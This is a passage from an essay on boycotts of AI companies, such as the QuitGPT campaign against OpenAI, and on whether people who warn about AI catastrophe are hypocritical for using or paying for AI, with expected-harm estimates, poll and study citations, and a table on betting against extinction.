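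ChatGPT's share of American mobile chatbot use had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before the boycott, while Google's Gemini had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Alberto and Fortune (2026). Claude's paying customers increased by 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes this growth to new products and marketing as well as the Pentagon dispute.

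The campaign has a better claim to have influenced OpenAI's policy. Within days of the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add a ban on intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the change to a widespread backlash and doesn't mention the boycott. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The backlash included the boycott, civil liberties critics and thousands of questions to Altman on social media. The people who cancelled may well have helped by Nefsky's conditions, even if the contract would have changed without them. The new wording fell short of the campaign's demands, which also included refusing to supply autonomous weapons and ending executives' donations to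 Trump and to the technology industry's political funds.

### Leaving one company or the whole technology

QuitGPT's organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement" and recommend Gemini and Claude as well as small privacy-focused chatbots. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the Pentagon dispute peaked. If nine in ten of the 200,000 cancelled subscriptions went to other AI companies at the same price, OpenAI lost $48 million a year but the industry lost only $4.8 million a year. The campaign therefore tested whether customers would punish one company and perhaps reward a less reckless one, not whether they would give up AI.

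The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter, argues in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that boycotts work when they have a clear target and good alternatives. He cites those against Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, and says that cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds. Two chosen successes don't show how often easy boycotts fail. For someone who fears AI itself, the bigger problem is that the good alternatives are also AI, so switching to them helps a boycott of OpenAI but does little to reduce the danger.

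In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, called for a boycott of generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks extinction unlikely but fears other catastrophes, such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. He objects that AI companies are taking irreversible risks without public consent and have no serious plan for controlling them. He would exempt older, more predictable software such as route planners, and would end the boycott if the companies solved their problems.

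This call came from one writer, not from an organised campaign with millions of pledges. Calls to sell AI shares on safety grounds, like the one on the Effective Altruism Forum, have been similarly informal. Some public campaigns warn people about the danger itself, which requires less of them than giving up AI would. The website *Do not accept*, for example, presents the loss of control over AI as terms and conditions that companies have signed everyone up for.

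In the argument about the AI fiction contest, one participant said that fossil fuel divestment became popular only once solar panels and batteries were cheap enough for investors to leave without losing money, and that AI has no such substitute. The critic replied that opposition from investors and the public also helps make alternatives to fossil fuels cheaper, by moving money into them, and that cheaper alternatives make regulation easier to pass. The critic added that AI often replaces things that still exist, such as specialised software and junior staff. Many uses of AI therefore have substitutes, though they usually cost more. People would have to make a real sacrifice to boycott all AI, whereas QuitGPT mostly asked them to change apps.

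### The fiction contest and the coal-fired steak

Promotion can matter far more than the promoter's own spending. One critic had no great objection to a climate activist who drives or heats a house with gas. But an activist who praised the usefulness of coal and ran a contest for the best coal-grilled steak would seem very strange, while one who ran a contest for the best solar-cooked veggie burger would not. The critic thought people who warn about extinction and then run a contest for AI-written fiction are doing something like the coal contest.

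One defender of the organisers estimated that entrants spent perhaps a few thousand dollars on AI, of which a few hundred might be left for training a bigger model. In return, readers might get some excellent stories. The organisers were writers, so it was natural for them to wonder whether AI could write well. Some had used fiction to express ideas that mattered to them, and they presumably thought the world would benefit from more of it.

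The critic put the contest's benefit at roughly zero. People already publish more good fiction than anyone can read, and one of the organisers had argued that society produces too much of it. Human authors enjoy writing, so a contest for them would also have produced stories and given more pleasure. The critic thought it selfish to add to the risk of catastrophe to satisfy one's curiosity. That is too dismissive, since a contest can also show what AI can do, and readers can enjoy a new novel even when there are already plenty.

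The amount of harm depends mainly on how many people the contest attracted to AI. With a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, an *m* of 0.001 and a life valued at $10 million, each dollar spent on AI does about $5 of expected harm. If entrants spent $3,000, their spending did about $15,000 of expected harm. If the publicity brought in 100 new subscribers for a year, they would pay $24,000 and add about $120,000. Neither person in the argument knew whether the contest brought in 100 subscribers or none. The contest could also have made some readers more worried about AI by showing how good it had become.

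The critic was at least as concerned that promotion makes AI harder to regulate. Praise from a well-known pessimist might do more for AI's reputation than praise from a salesman. The defender thought one contest had a tiny effect compared with everything else that makes AI popular. Both could be right, because a tiny effect on regulation might still matter more than a few thousand dollars of spending.

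The steak comparison fits someone who wants people to stop using AI better than it fits someone who likes today's models and fears only their successors. A campaigner against nuclear weapons can praise nuclear power without contradiction. They should worry, though, if the same companies use the profits from nuclear power to build bombs, and AI companies similarly use their revenue to develop stronger models.

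### What hypocrisy proves

In October 2026, Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the company Verb, said of all people who oppose data centres or AI in general that "they're using it". TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) presented this as evidence of hypocrisy. Polls don't establish that all of them use AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, anywhere from half to all of the people who expected net harm from AI may have used it.

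The question in TechSpot's headline also differs from the choice people face. Someone might gladly give up ChatGPT if that would shut down the data centres, but if she cancels, she loses the product and the data centres stay open. People who would vote for higher taxes but don't send the government extra money are in a similar position, and most of them aren't hypocrites.

Even if a person really is inconsistent, that doesn't make their warning false. A doctor who smokes can be right that cigarettes are dangerous, and someone who uses AI to write a speech about its dangers can be right about them too.

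Inconsistency can, however, weaken someone's standing to blame others. If a subscriber scolds her neighbour for funding AI companies, he can ask why she excuses herself. She might still be right that both of them should cancel, but she is in a poor position to complain about him. If she instead asks for a law that would stop both of them from paying for dangerous AI, she isn't claiming an exemption. She can consistently subscribe while saying that governments should regulate AI, but not while saying that nobody should give these companies money.

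Hypocrisy can also make people less willing to listen. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) tested this in two large online surveys, reported in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*. Participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transport. The surveys randomly varied whether the researcher's carbon footprint was large or small. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and participants' stated intentions to save energy, whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

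A second paper, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies a speaker recommended. Speakers who had since cut their own emissions recovered most of their credibility. Both papers measured what people said after reading a description, which may differ from what they would do after hearing someone they already trust.

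The second paper is more relevant to AI, because most people who warn about AI are asking for new laws, not advising listeners to cancel their subscriptions. If audiences react in the same way, a prominent campaigner has a reason to cut back that a private user lacks. Her $240 hardly matters to the company, but losing her audience's trust could seriously harm her campaign. Unlike someone who has never flown, however, a speaker who has never used a chatbot may seem ignorant and lose credibility, so the most persuasive policy might be to use AI sparingly and explain why.

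### If you believed it, you wouldn't buy it

Some critics go further and infer that people who fear AI but pay for it don't really believe what they say. How much a purchase reveals depends on how likely a sincere believer would be to make it. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that a speaker is sincere or exaggerating, and that 80% of exaggerators subscribe to AI. If only 10% of sincere people would subscribe, learning that the speaker does should lower the listener's estimate of their sincerity from 50% to

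0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If 70% of sincere people would subscribe, the estimate only falls to about 47%.

The second case seems closer to the truth, because a subscription raises the buyer's own risk of dying by far too little to give frightened people a selfish reason to abstain. A purchase could show that the buyer doesn't care much about strangers, or thinks *m* is close to zero, but it is almost no evidence of whether they expect a catastrophe.

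One software developer who took part in the argument about the contest thinks superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 20 years and that people would almost certainly lose control of it. In 2022 the developer decided not to buy AI shares, despite correctly expecting their price to rise. They have cut their personal spending on AI to a single $20 plan, which they use to check what AI can do. But they use AI at work because they need the job. Someone who saw only the work account could easily conclude that the developer wasn't worried.

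Working for an AI company is stronger evidence of insincerity than buying a subscription, since an employee can have a much larger effect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Fortune (2026) reported that two of his colleagues supported the post he was responding to, which said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. A safety researcher who believes this may stay because he thinks his work reduces the danger, just as George the chemist might take the weapons job to slow the research down. A sceptic's inference that people who meant it would resign is more reasonable for an executive who says the danger is enormous and does nothing except speed up development. Even then, the executive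 might believe that competitors would do the same, or that the benefits justify the risk.

### Betting on the end of the world

Critics also argue that people who expect a catastrophe should bet against the market, but a bet that pays out when everyone dies is useless because nobody will be alive to collect. Betting that AI shares will fall could bankrupt a pessimist before they are proved right, because companies that own AI powerful enough to be lethal may first become extremely valuable.

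A pessimist can profit only from a bet that pays in advance. For example, a sceptic hands over $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if they are both alive. If safe investments earn 4% a year, $100 would grow to $148 in that time. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at *p*, and who values money equally at either date apart from the interest it could earn, should be willing to promise up to

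$148 ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Largest repayment worth promising | Equivalent yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $164 | 5.1% |
| 50% | $296 | 11.5% |
| 99% | $14,800 | 65% |

Someone who puts the chance at 10% would gain from borrowing only at rates below 5.1%, and most banks charge more than that for a personal loan, so their finances could look like everyone else's. But someone who says they are 99% sure should find almost any loan attractive, and it is fair to ask why they are paying into a pension instead. They might answer that there is nothing they want to buy, that banks expect monthly repayments long before the ten years are up, or that they don't want to leave their family in debt if they are wrong. These answers are reasonable, but their savings are still better evidence of doubt than their chatbot subscription is.

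Calm markets aren't strong evidence against the danger. If every investor thought there was a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, they would want roughly one extra percentage point of return a year from all long-term investments, because extinction would make a farm or a government bond as worthless as a share in OpenAI. AI shares wouldn't have to fall relative to other investments, and interest rates change by a percentage point for many other reasons.
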